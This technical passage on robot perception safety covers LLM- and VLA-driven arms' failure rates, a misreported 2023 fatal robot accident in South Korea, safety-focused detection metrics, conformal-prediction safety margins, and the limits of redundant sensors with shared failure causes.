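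The arm's protective stop worked despite the agent's mistakes because it did not depend on the camera, but it came only after contact, too late to protect anything fragile. Talwar and colleagues attribute the perception failures to classical computer vision and suggest that deep learning might solve them, but their trials don't test this. The language model, the only learned component, chose the detection settings, wrote most of the perception code and interpreted the pictures, so the fault could lie with it or with the classical vision methods.

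Five trials per task are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and so were the obstacle trials with glass described earlier. A larger model might also make fewer mistakes. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboARC*, connected two of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to a real arm and gave each eight consecutive attempts to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire before contact in its first four attempts and 94% in its last four, and completed the wire in the final two. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 63%. The scores don't separate contact caused by the model misjudging the wire's position from contact caused by the arm moving inaccurately.

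### Simulated robots with and without the right geometry

Simulation can separate those two causes, because the simulator records the position of every object. The RoboARC study, which took place mostly in simulation, has 90 puzzles, such as passing a part through a gap barely wider than itself, in which only a few movements work. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of them when it had the simulator's full data and could start again after a mistake. It solved 43% when it had only camera and depth images, robot readings and a single attempt.

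To find out what was missing, Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved with full data but failed without it. They supplied one kind of information at a time and ran each puzzle three times.

| Information added to the sensor data | Runs solved, out of 45 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 24% |
| Position and orientation of each object | 13 | 29% |
| Shape of each part | 17 | 38% |
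| Both | 27 | 60% |
| Both, plus the simulator's internal state | 32 | 71% |

Position alone helped little because the arm also has to clear an object's edges. The agents' own estimates fit this explanation. Across all the agents tested, the best estimate of a part's position in each trial was typically within 1.5 mm, but the best estimate of its size was typically off by 13.9 mm on the worst side. If the estimate makes that side too short, the planner treats about 14 mm of occupied space as free, in puzzles with gaps of a few millimetres. But the size errors were about as large in solved trials as in failed ones, so they don't explain on their own why a particular run failed.

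The increase in success rate from 24% to 60% also overstates the effect on an average task, because the researchers chose puzzles where extra information was likely to matter. Even when given exact positions and shapes, the agent failed 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also labelled the failed attempts. When the agents had only sensor data, 5% of failed attempts counted as perception errors, 25% as planning errors and 38% as execution errors. The labels describe how an attempt failed rather than why, so if an agent misjudged a part's shape and the arm then hit the part, the attempt counted as a planning error. A workplace record that lists a worker as "struck by robot" also leaves out the cause.

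Vision-language-action models did much worse on these puzzles. Four models that had not been trained on the tasks made 216 attempts at 18 puzzles and solved none. The gripper touched the right object in 31–61% of attempts, depending on the model.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, studied a vision-language-action (VLA) model that had won a 2025 competition in simulated homes. Eight robotics experts divided up 500 recordings, ten attempts at each of 50 household chores, and noted what went wrong. Failed grasps were the most common error. Collisions were also frequent, almost always with something the robot was not handling at the time, such as furniture or a container.

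The rooms were generally tidy, and most of the objects were part of the chore, like the table where the robot had to put the plates, so clutter is not a good explanation. The experts worked from video, so they could not tell whether the model had missed the table or had detected it and moved badly.

The competition's scoring ignored these collisions because it considered only where the target objects ended up. Rasouli and colleagues reran the winner and the runner-up on 20 chores and counted harmful consequences. For supporting objects such as a chopping board, they counted a violation if the robot knocked the object down or moved it more than 10 cm. The winning model achieved none of its goals when cooking cabbage but still averaged 1.5 such violations. The average over all 20 chores was 0.35. Better models could have more of these accidents at first, because they would reach the worktop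 more often and have more chances to knock things off it.

### The South Korean worker and the box

On 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man in his forties at a packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor when it pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his head and chest. An early agency report in the Korea Times, *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), cited police as saying that the machine appeared to have malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box", and this account spread around the world.

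The police contradicted that account within days. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at Goseong police station, as saying that the machine was not an advanced, AI-powered robot and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. A second, unnamed officer said that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot, and that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

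Other outlets still carried the first version. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) opens by reporting that the robot "could not differentiate" the man from a box, then quotes Kang further down. VOA Learning English's *Industrial Robot Crushes Worker in South Korea* (2023), adapted from two agencies' reports, reports that a police official was considering whether the robot had misidentified the man, which is nearly the reverse of the quotation in The Star. The AI Incident Database's *Unnamed South Gyeongsang province produce distribution center* page lists the death as incident 599 and repeats the claim that the robot failed to differentiate the man from the boxes.

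That wording is true in the sense that a light beam can't differentiate them, but it suggests a system that misclassified what was in front of it. The police statements point to a much simpler machine, so on this evidence the death does not count as a failure of learned vision. It resembles the one at the Australian fertiliser factory, where a man set off a sensor intended for the goods. The reports leave open what type of sensor the robot had, why it could move while the man was within reach, and what finally stopped it. Police were still investigating whether the machine was defective or badly designed, and early evidence pointed to human error.

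### Few reports of cameras that missed a person

None of the accidents above involved a camera-based safeguard that missed someone in a collaborative cell. The closest documented cases come from laboratory tests, such as Bricher and Müller's, in which body recognition failed to detect a person in some poses.

One reason is probably that few cells rely on learned vision to protect people. The cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied used a laser scanner instead, and MiR does not count its 3D cameras as a safety measure. Most misses also cause no harm, so nobody reports them. A bump from a force-limited arm may leave no injury. Even when an injury is serious, the entry may record only that a robot struck an employee.

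The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that these safeguards work. It makes many deaths from such misses unlikely, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody has published how many hours these cells have run. Suppose 200 cells each ran for 2,000 hours in a year, or 400,000 hours in total, without an injury. The true rate could still be as high as one injury per 130,000 hours at 95% confidence, or about three a year across those cells.

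The miss rate could be far higher than the injury rate. A company can start measuring it by saving the images, the map and the planned path whenever the robot makes a protective stop or touches something unexpectedly. The company also needs recordings from normal operation, because a camera that misses a person doesn't trigger a stop.

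## Measuring the errors that matter and setting a safety margin from them

Before recordings from a working cell can be useful, someone has to decide what to count in them. Developers of vision networks usually report averages, such as the share of objects a detector found or its average error in estimating distance. These averages give the same weight to a jar in the arm's path and a jar at the other end of the shelf, so a network's score can improve without the robot becoming any safer.

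### What average scores hide

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which combines the share of real objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a car that must detect one vehicle to avoid a crash but can safely ignore another. Average precision counts both vehicles equally. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares precision with a score that penalises missed objects where a collision is possible. In two of its simulated tests, precision was similar (0.50 and 0.43), but the safety score was 0.47 in one and 0.19 in the other.

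Plain accuracy can be even less informative. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) reports 97.0% accuracy for a sensor meant for work cells that people share with robots. The sensor missed 17 of the 1,057 frames that called for an alarm and raised false alarms in 16 of the 57 frames that called for none, or 28%. An alarm that was always on would have been 95% accurate on the same frames.

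Tests also count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by enough, where overlap means the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose an object is 40 cm wide and two predicted boxes match its height. A 32 cm wide box inside the object's outline scores 32/40 = 0.8, and a 50 cm wide box that encloses the object also scores 40/50 = 0.8. The narrow box leaves 8 cm of the object in space the robot treats as free, whereas the wide one only reduces the room the robot has to move. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, consider the measure unsuitable for robot navigation because it scores these two errors the same. They trained their own detector with a penalty that depends mainly on how much of the real object sticks out of the box.

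Mean depth error has the same weakness. A mean of 1 cm could come from an error of 1 cm at every pixel, which a planner can allow for. It could also come from an image that is correct except for the 4% of pixels that show a glass jar, which are 25 cm too far away.

### Four measures for a robot arm

Better measures count only errors that could lead to contact or to an unnecessary stop.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to compare it with |
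|---|---|---|
| Phantom clearance in the swept volume | Share of the truly occupied space there that the map reports as free | Zero for any object the arm could hit hard enough to matter |
| Longest run of missed frames | Longest time a person in view goes undetected | The detection gap that the separation distance allows for |
| Worst error by object type and distance | Furthest that a surface appears behind its true position, listed separately for each type and distance | The clearance the planner keeps |
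| False stops per hour | Stops with nobody in the protected area, per hour of normal work | What production and staff will tolerate |

The phantom clearance measure is |O ∩ F ∩ S| / |O ∩ S|, where O is the space that is actually occupied, F is the space marked free in the map, and S is the swept volume. If a reach to the soup can would pass through part of the jar and the jar is missing from the map, the result is 100%, even though less than 1% of the shelf's volume is mapped incorrectly. If the planner allows paths through unknown cells, F has to include those cells too.

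The engineer must choose the movements, such as a fixed set of typical reaches, before looking at the map. A planner that works from the faulty map selects only cells marked as free, so all the occupied space on its path is phantom clearance and the result is always 100%. Listing every object that the map misses completely also helps, because a cable takes up so little volume that missing it barely changes the percentage.

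Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared how collisions are affected by the share of frames with a detection and by the length of the gaps between detections. They ran the Apollo driving software in a simulator and made the car ahead disappear from its input at random, for intervals of varying length. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the software could cope with frequent misses if each was short.

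The 75% applies to one driving program following one car, and an arm near a person tolerates much less. The example arm's 20 cm allowance covers two missed frames, but the arm can easily block the view for longer than that. *SERoCS* (2018) describes an assembly robot that briefly lost track of a person because of occlusion, and warns that a longer loss would be very dangerous.

Misses also matter more at some distances than at others. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) groups objects by how imminent a collision is and calculates the share detected in each group. In a robot cell, the equivalent is a separate miss rate for people inside the protective separation distance. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) shows why a single figure isn't enough, with an example in which the network did not detect a pedestrian until 2.5 seconds before contact. Such a late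 detection could be harmless or fatal, depending on how quickly the vehicle can stop.

None of these measures has a proven link to injuries in robot cells. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checked its own driving measure against the collision rate in simulations where the car reacted to what it detected. Makers of robot arms could run a similar check by putting recorded errors into a simulated cell and counting contacts.

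### A test set of difficult cases

A test set for a robot arm should include the conditions that cause sensors and networks to fail: glass, clear plastic, polished metal, thin cables, gloved hands near the gripper, people who crouch or lie under equipment, direct sun, and near darkness. The engineer should test each at several distances and in combination, because the system may miss a black glove in dim light even when neither the glove nor the light alone causes a miss.

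In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) built such a set for a laboratory cell with a robot arm and three ceiling cameras. They looked for situations where detectors performed poorly, recorded more of them and tested again. The situations included a person bending down to tie a shoe, a person behind the box they were carrying and people whose clothing covered them completely. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in the images, about 25%.

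The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so that figure isn't an estimate for a normal shift. A company needs a set like theirs to find out what its detector misses, and a separate sample of ordinary encounters to measure how often it misses people in practice. If engineers retrain the network on the hard cases, they need new ones for the next test.

Germany's accident insurers have a fixed procedure for testing cameras that detect people near construction and farm machines. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) requires a test person to take up at least 20 positions in full view and 10 with about a third of the body hidden. Each position is tested twice, once with the person wearing a helmet and high-visibility vest and once with neither, for a total of at least 60 trials. The person kneels in some of them. The testers cover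 the camera before each trial so that an earlier detection can't help the system. The system must warn in every trial and must never mistake a cylinder about as tall as a crouching person for a human, even when the cylinder is wrapped in high-visibility material.

The procedure allows lighting from 50 to 80,000 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to bright sun, but excludes heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. The machine stands still throughout, so a robot arm needs further trials in which it moves, since its own body can hide the person.

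ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for farm robots, has testers record the distance, angle, lighting and degree of occlusion for each trial, along with the result. It requires a detection rate for each scenario as well as an overall rate. With those records, an engineer can tell whether ten misses are spread over the whole test or all come from one person kneeling at 2 m.

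The reference for what was actually there must not share the tested system's weaknesses. If people label images from the same camera, they can't mark a worker whom that camera did not capture. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used hand-labelled operators' heads in a recorded video, which can reveal what the network missed in the images but not what the camera failed to capture. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* uses a separate high-speed camera to check that the robot keeps its distance. For glass objects, applying matt paint, as Weibel and colleagues did, gives a reliable shape, as would touching the object with a measuring probe.

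### Why frames are not independent trials

An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images but may show only a few dozen encounters with people. If the network misses a kneeling worker in one frame, it will probably miss the worker in the next, because the posture and light are the same. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this correlation between errors to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a black surface that absorbs a laser scanner's light.

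If a network misses people in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten trillion. If the overall miss rate is still 5% but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 50.

Kurzidem and colleagues calculated how many frames they would have to combine to get below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the limit for performance level b. They write that nine would be enough if the frames are statistically independent, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Their own examples violate that condition, because tying a shoe takes much longer than nine frames.

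Even if the frames were independent, the calculation would have another problem, because 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine frames and the limit is per hour. At 30 frames a second, a person who stays in view for an hour appears in 12,000 such groups. The expected number of complete misses is then about 0.05 an hour, roughly 5,000 times the limit.

Some causes produce nearly independent errors. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts rain, which can disturb each measurement separately, with a reflective car body, which disturbs all of them. Combining frames helps against the first kind of noise but slows the response. It does little to help detect a worker whose protective suit is unlike anything in the training images.

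The encounter, which begins when a person enters the monitored area and ends when they leave, is a safer unit to count. The network fails an encounter if it loses the person for longer than the separation distance allows. Encounters may still not be independent, for example if the same worker kneels at the same machine every morning. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects rather than trials, so 100 attempts with one wine glass count as one object.

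### How many encounters a low miss rate requires

If a network misses people with probability p per encounter, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a record with no misses, statisticians usually reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit on p, which is about 3/n and is known as the rule of three. No misses in 300 encounters therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

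The rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples. *Physical AI* gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. By the same calculation, the 60 trials in the German test support a miss rate below about 5%, and only for people and conditions like those tested. A system that misses one person in 50 would pass all 60 trials about 30% of the time.

To support a rate of one miss in a million encounters, a company needs 3 million encounters without a miss. A cell with 100 encounters a day would take 82 years to reach that number. Three hundred cells could reach it in 100 days if they all ran the same software in similar conditions. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters.

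A new version of the network also restarts the count, because its misses may differ from the old version's. DGUV Test requires that users can identify the active software version, which is necessary for keeping such a record.

### Turning errors into a margin

Testing shows how large the robot's perception errors get, and the planner can then keep that much further from obstacles. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the measured errors into a margin with a stated failure rate, without requiring any knowledge of how the network works. In an extended version of *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied it to a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms full of chairs.

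They began with 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs in random places. In every room, they ran an existing network, 3DETR, on depth data from a fixed set of robot positions. The network predicted boxes around the chairs, and they compared these boxes with the chairs' true positions.

Each room then received one score, the smallest distance by which all the boxes must grow on every side to cover the real obstacles from every position:

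U = min q such that A ⊆ B_s + q for every position s

A is the space the obstacles occupy, and B_s is the space inside the boxes predicted from position s. Suppose a room contains one chair. From one position, the predicted box covers the chair completely. From a second, 10 cm of the backrest sticks out of the box, and from a third, 30 cm sticks out. The room's score is the largest of these errors, 30 cm.

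A chair that the network misses altogether produces a large score, because the software always keeps the 15 most likely boxes and the nearest one has to grow until it covers the chair. If a network returns no boxes, there is nothing to enlarge. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which applies the method to moving objects, gives a missing prediction an infinite score.

The next step is to sort the scores from smallest to largest. For N rooms and a calibration level ε, the margin is the score with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 rooms and ε = 10%, 401 × 0.9 = 360.9, so the margin is the 361st smallest score.

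This rank works because a new room from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 361/401 (90.02%) chance that its score is no larger than the 361st. The 360th score would give only 89.8%. The robot then enlarges every predicted box by the chosen margin and plans around the enlarged boxes.

### A guarantee for one set of rooms

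The 90% is an average over all the sets of 400 rooms a company could collect. The company collects only one set, and if those rooms happen to be unusually easy, the margin will be too small for as long as the robot uses it.

Mei and colleagues therefore used a stricter, dataset-conditional guarantee. For a given dataset, the share of new rooms that the margin covers follows a known beta distribution. In this example, its parameters are 361 and 40, so the share is above 86.3% with 99% probability. The company can then be 99% confident that the margin will fail in no more than about 13.7% of new rooms. The researchers' target was at most 15% with the same confidence, which a calibration level of 10% would meet.

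The stricter guarantee requires a larger margin when the calibration set is smaller. With 200 rooms for retraining the network and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m, and the robot reached its goal in 94 of 100 test rooms. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m, and the robot reached its goal in 76.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

With the original network, the margin was 0.75 m in simulation, and the researchers used 0.73 m on a real Unitree Go1 robot. When they calculated the margin from errors averaged over robot positions, instead of from the worst position in each room, it was only 0.05 m in simulation and 0.02 m on the robot.

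| Test | Margin based on | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 new rooms | Worst position in each room | 0 |
| | Average over positions | 14 |
| Real robot at 0.4 m/s, 30 layouts | Worst position in each room | 3 |
| | Average over positions | 15 |
| Real robot at 1.5 m/s, 15 layouts | Worst position in each room | 3 |
| | Average over positions | 10 |

The averaged margin fails because the robot's path determines which views it gets, and the margin changes the path. A robot may see chairs mostly from angles that were rare in the calibration data. When the researchers changed one planner setting, collisions with the averaged margin fell from 14 to 2 in 100 rooms, but the number of rooms where the map marked part of an obstacle as free rose from 54 to 64. A margin set for the worst position holds whichever path the planner takes, as long as the robot stays at the positions tested.

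The real trials are consistent with the promised 85% but are too few to confirm it. With 3 collisions in 30 layouts, the true collision rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. At higher speed there were 3 collisions in 15, which is above the 15% limit, but a system that just met the limit would do at least that badly about 40% of the time. The advantage over the averaged margin is much better established.

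A 0.75 m margin would be useless on the soup can's shelf, which is only 0.90 m wide. The margin is that large because the boxes fitted the chairs poorly, so an arm with a short-range camera would need its own calibration and might get a much smaller margin. The shape of the prediction also matters. When Mei and colleagues turned the chairs at random angles, the margin around the boxes grew to 1.10 m. They then used a network that predicts the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface, and treated a point as occupied if its predicted distance was below a calibrated threshold. With this method the robot reached its goal far more often, still without collisions.

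### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee assumes that nothing in the room moves. As the robot walks, its software combines the views and continues to mark a place as free once any view has shown it to be free, which quickly shrinks the enlarged boxes. A person who steps into such a place afterwards would not appear in the map. Mei and colleagues list the assumption of static obstacles as a limitation. A robot that works near people needs a separate way to detect them.

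Calibration also covers only what the robot can see. The software leaves hidden parts of obstacles out of the scores, so a jar behind a cereal box doesn't affect the margin. The researchers' planner stays within space known to be free. If a planner treats unknown space as free, the margin won't stop the arm from hitting the jar.

The new rooms must also resemble the calibration rooms. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. Errors measured on chairs in a simulator don't show how large the errors on hanging cables will be. For an arm, a "room" could be one arrangement of the shelf, but 400 arrangements that one engineer sets up in an afternoon probably resemble each other more than they resemble next year's stock.

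The failure rate also applies across rooms, but an arm bolted to the floor may work in the same room for ten years. For that arm, a 10% rate means a one-in-ten chance that the margin is too small for its room. If it is, the arm's vision system might mark the same occupied space as free every day.

An average over rooms can hide total failure on one kind of object. Suppose 20 of the 400 rooms contain a glass table that the network never detects and no enlargement can cover. Those rooms have infinite scores and fill the last 20 places, but the 361st score is still finite. The guarantee holds because only 5% of rooms contain the table, but the robot can hit it in every one of those rooms. *Predictive Semantic Safety* states that its guarantee is an average over cases and doesn't apply to any particular scene.

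An engineer can calibrate glass scenes separately. This gives a margin for glass or, if the scores are infinite, shows that no margin works. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) goes further by varying the calibrated uncertainty with the camera image, but it covers errors in predicting the robot's own motion, not missed obstacles.

Conformal prediction needs very large calibration sets to guarantee very low failure rates. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) requires ε ≥ 1/(n + 1), where ε is the failure rate and n is the number of rooms, so a rate of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 rooms. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest score in the set, and one room with an undetected glass table makes it infinite. The dataset-conditional version at 99% confidence needs about 46,000 rooms. Conformal prediction is therefore limited by the same shortage of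 data as the rule of three. It is practical for failure rates of a few per cent, which may be acceptable for knocking over cardboard boxes but not for hitting people.

### Uncertainty scores without a guarantee

Many systems use a network's confidence to set the margin. Mei and colleagues tested a method that enlarged each box more when the detector was less confident. With this method, the robot reached its goal in 97 of 100 simulated rooms, compared with 90 for the calibrated margin. But it collided in 3 rooms instead of none, and its map marked part of an obstacle as free space in 67 rooms instead of 7.

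Another common approach is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes such ensembles as better calibrated but computationally demanding. The networks also tend to make the same errors. If they all learned from images in which glass was assigned the depth of the wall behind it, they will agree on the wrong distance.

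Unlike a fixed margin, though, these scores can vary from scene to scene. A fixed margin wastes space around a cardboard box and may be too small around a shiny post. *Predictive Semantic Safety* combines the two methods by dividing each error by the size of error expected in that situation, then applying conformal prediction to the result. The margin is therefore larger where larger errors are expected. If the expected sizes are inaccurate, the guarantee still holds on average, because they are fixed before calibration. But the margin can be too small in some situations and needlessly large in others.

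## Adding a second sensor that fails differently

Few companies can collect the three million encounters needed to prove that a robot misses only one person in a million. A common alternative is to add a second channel, meaning another sensor with its own processing that can also stop the robot. If the first channel misses a worker, the second may still detect them, depending on why the first failed. A second depth camera helps if a connector comes loose on the first, but a black sleeve can be invisible to both.

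### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two channels each miss one in 1,000 encounters with a person, and the robot stops if either channel detects the person. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same encounter with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both channels miss (a common-cause failure). The shared cause alone produces a joint miss with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Coincidences among the remaining misses add less than one in a million, so the total is about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times the figure for independent channels.

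A third channel with the same weakness leaves the rate at about one in 20,000. Halving every channel's miss rate while the shared part stays at 5% improves it only to one in 40,000. Reducing the shared part to 1% improves it to about one in 91,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, write the same relationship as

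p_system ≈ ρp + p²

where p is the miss rate of each channel and ρ the correlation between their failures. They wanted to know whether redundancy could make testing affordable. If the channels are independent, a company only has to show that each misses fewer than one encounter in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per channel. But it also has to show that the correlation is close enough to zero. By their formula, that takes about 2.7 million encounters, nearly as many as testing the pair directly. The case for independence therefore has to rest partly on how the sensors work.

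A much smaller test can still reveal that two detectors tend to fail together. *Differences in Detection* (2026) proposes sorting the objects in a test set by whether both detectors, only one or neither found them. Suppose two detectors each miss ten people in 10,000 encounters. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same person in only about one in 100 tests of this size, so even one shared miss is a good reason to look for a common cause.

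### What each kind of sensor misses

ABB lists a safety laser scanner system for its robots with a protective field of 4 m and performance level d. SICK lists a time-of-flight safety camera with the same range and performance level c. Fortop's *Radar-based volumetric safety barrier* gives a range of 0.5 to 5 m for an Inxpect safety radar, and Inxpect (2023) advertises response times below 100 milliseconds. All these figures come from manufacturers or sellers.

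In *Collision Avoidance in Healthcare Robotics Using mm-Wave Radar Fusion*, Schmidt, Masannek and colleagues compare the main alternatives for hospital robots. They say that capacitive skins, which detect a nearby body by its effect on an electric field, have a range of less than 10 cm. Ultrasonic sensors have narrow beams, and temperature affects their readings. Touch sensors respond only after contact.

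| Sensor | Typical range | Response time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | 4 m | About 0.1 s | Anything above or below its scanning plane, and glass |
| Time-of-flight camera | 4 m | At least one frame (33 ms at 30 frames a second), plus processing | Dark clothing, glass, anything behind another object |
| Radar | 0.5–5 m | Under 0.1 s | Objects with weak reflections, people behind metal, and people who keep still if the software filters out stationary echoes |
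| Ultrasound | A few metres | 12 ms for an echo from 2 m, plus processing | Objects outside the beam, soft clothing, surfaces that deflect the sound |
| Capacitive skin | Under 10 cm | 11 ms between readings at 90 Hz | Anything further away, and nearby objects when moisture or electrical interference disturbs the field |
| Touch skin or bumper | None | After contact | Everything before contact, and contact outside the covered area |

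The 90 Hz in the table is the minimum rate that imec, a Belgian research centre, recommends for improved proximity sensors. At 1 m/s, the example arm from the section on dangerous movements travels 25 cm before it stops, so it would hit a hand first detected at 10 cm even if the sensor's readings were instant. With the same reaction time and braking, it could stop in time for a stationary hand only at speeds up to about 0.55 m/s.

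A radar's coverage also depends on its mounting. Fortop gives a vertical angle of 20 degrees for the Inxpect sensor. If the sensor points horizontally from a height of 1 m, its beam covers heights from about 0.5 to 1.5 m at a distance of 3 m, and passes above a worker lying on the floor there. An Inxpect manual describes a "tolerance area" at the limits of the field, where detection depends on the characteristics of the object or person.

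A fault in a touch skin can look the same as no contact. Schmidt and colleagues describe covers made of two conductive layers that meet under pressure. Such a cover gives no signal when it is untouched or when a wire is broken. A common remedy is to connect the layers through a large resistor so that a small current always flows. Contact increases this current and a break stops it, so the electronics can distinguish a broken wire from an untouched cover.

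### Pairs that share a blind spot

Different types of sensors often depend on the same physical effect. Laser scanners and depth cameras both rely on light, so both can miss a glass wall. An ultrasonic sensor can detect the wall because glass reflects sound.

| Pair | What both can miss | A partner that fails differently |
|---|---|---|
| Two depth cameras | Glass and polished metal | Ultrasound |
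| Two time-of-flight cameras | Black clothing | Radar |
| Two networks using one camera | Anything the camera did not capture, and objects missing from both sets of training images | A different type of sensor with simpler processing |
| Two radars | A person behind a steel cabinet | A camera on the other side of the cabinet |

Weather is another shared cause of error outdoors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) names fog, heavy rain and snow as apparent common causes for cameras and laser scanners. The two sensors may still err differently, since fog can hide an object from a camera while the droplets produce a phantom obstacle in a laser scan. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensing principles can often minimise common influences but not eliminate them.

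Two sensors can also fail together because they share a power supply, computer, clock or bracket. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration faults can shift measurements while every sensor still appears healthy. Giving more weight to the sensor that looks more reliable doesn't correct such a shift. Delayed or frozen images can also corrupt the data before the software combines it.

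Neural networks share errors even when engineers train them separately. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using different architectures barely changed the correlations.

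With a correlation of 0.58, the second network would help little. Two channels that each miss one encounter in 1,000 would both miss about one in 1,700. In a further test, five networks received different views of three-dimensional digits, and the correlation fell to about 0.25, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of one in 4,000. These were toy problems on which the networks often failed, so the correlation between rare misses in a robot cell could be quite different.

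Training two networks with a mild penalty for shared errors improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty reduced the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Architecture mattered more in a driving simulation. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined seven detectors in pairs and groups of three. For each group, they calculated the average share of items in an image that every detector got wrong, counting both missed and phantom objects.

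| Detectors | Errors common to all |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n | 13.1% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% |
| YOLOv8n, RT-DETR and FCOS | 5.7% |

Three networks from the YOLO family shared more errors than a single YOLO network paired with FCOS, which has a different design. Adding cameras also reduced shared errors, but less efficiently. When YOLOv8n ran on five cameras spread over 1.2 m, 9.7% of errors were shared, compared with 9.6% when YOLOv8n and RT-DETR used one camera. These figures include phantom objects as well as missed ones, so they are not miss rates. They also come from a simulator, which may not reproduce the lighting and materials that defeat real cameras.

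### Stop if either detects a person, or only if both do

The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of sensors. Suppose each channel misses one encounter in 1,000 and reports a phantom person twice an hour, for one second each time. False alarms in the table are assumed to be independent. The table has two figures for misses, one if they are fully independent and one if 5% of each channel's misses come from a shared cause that makes every channel miss at once.

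| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses with a 5% shared cause | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 an hour |
| Stop if either of two detects a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 an hour |
| Stop only if both detect a person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 450 hours |
| Stop if at least two of three do | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 150 hours |

Stopping the robot only when both channels detect a person almost eliminates false stops but doubles the misses, so it is a poor rule for protecting people. Stopping when either channel detects a person is safer but produces 32 false stops in an eight-hour shift. Fortop gives the Inxpect radar's restart time as 4 seconds, so each stop lasts at least that long.

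Majority voting usually avoids the trade-off less well than the table suggests. If 5% of false alarms also share a cause, such as a flash of sunlight, majority voting still stops the robot unnecessarily about once every ten hours. A more serious problem arises when two of the three channels have the same weakness. For example, two time-of-flight cameras can both miss a worker in black and outvote a radar that correctly detects the worker.

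A second channel doesn't necessarily shorten the reaction time either. Suppose a radar responds in 0.1 s and a camera system in 0.3 s. When both detect the worker, the radar stops the arm first. But the camera has to protect the worker when the radar fails, so the separation distance must allow for 0.3 s. If the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, the extra 0.2 s adds 52 cm to that distance.

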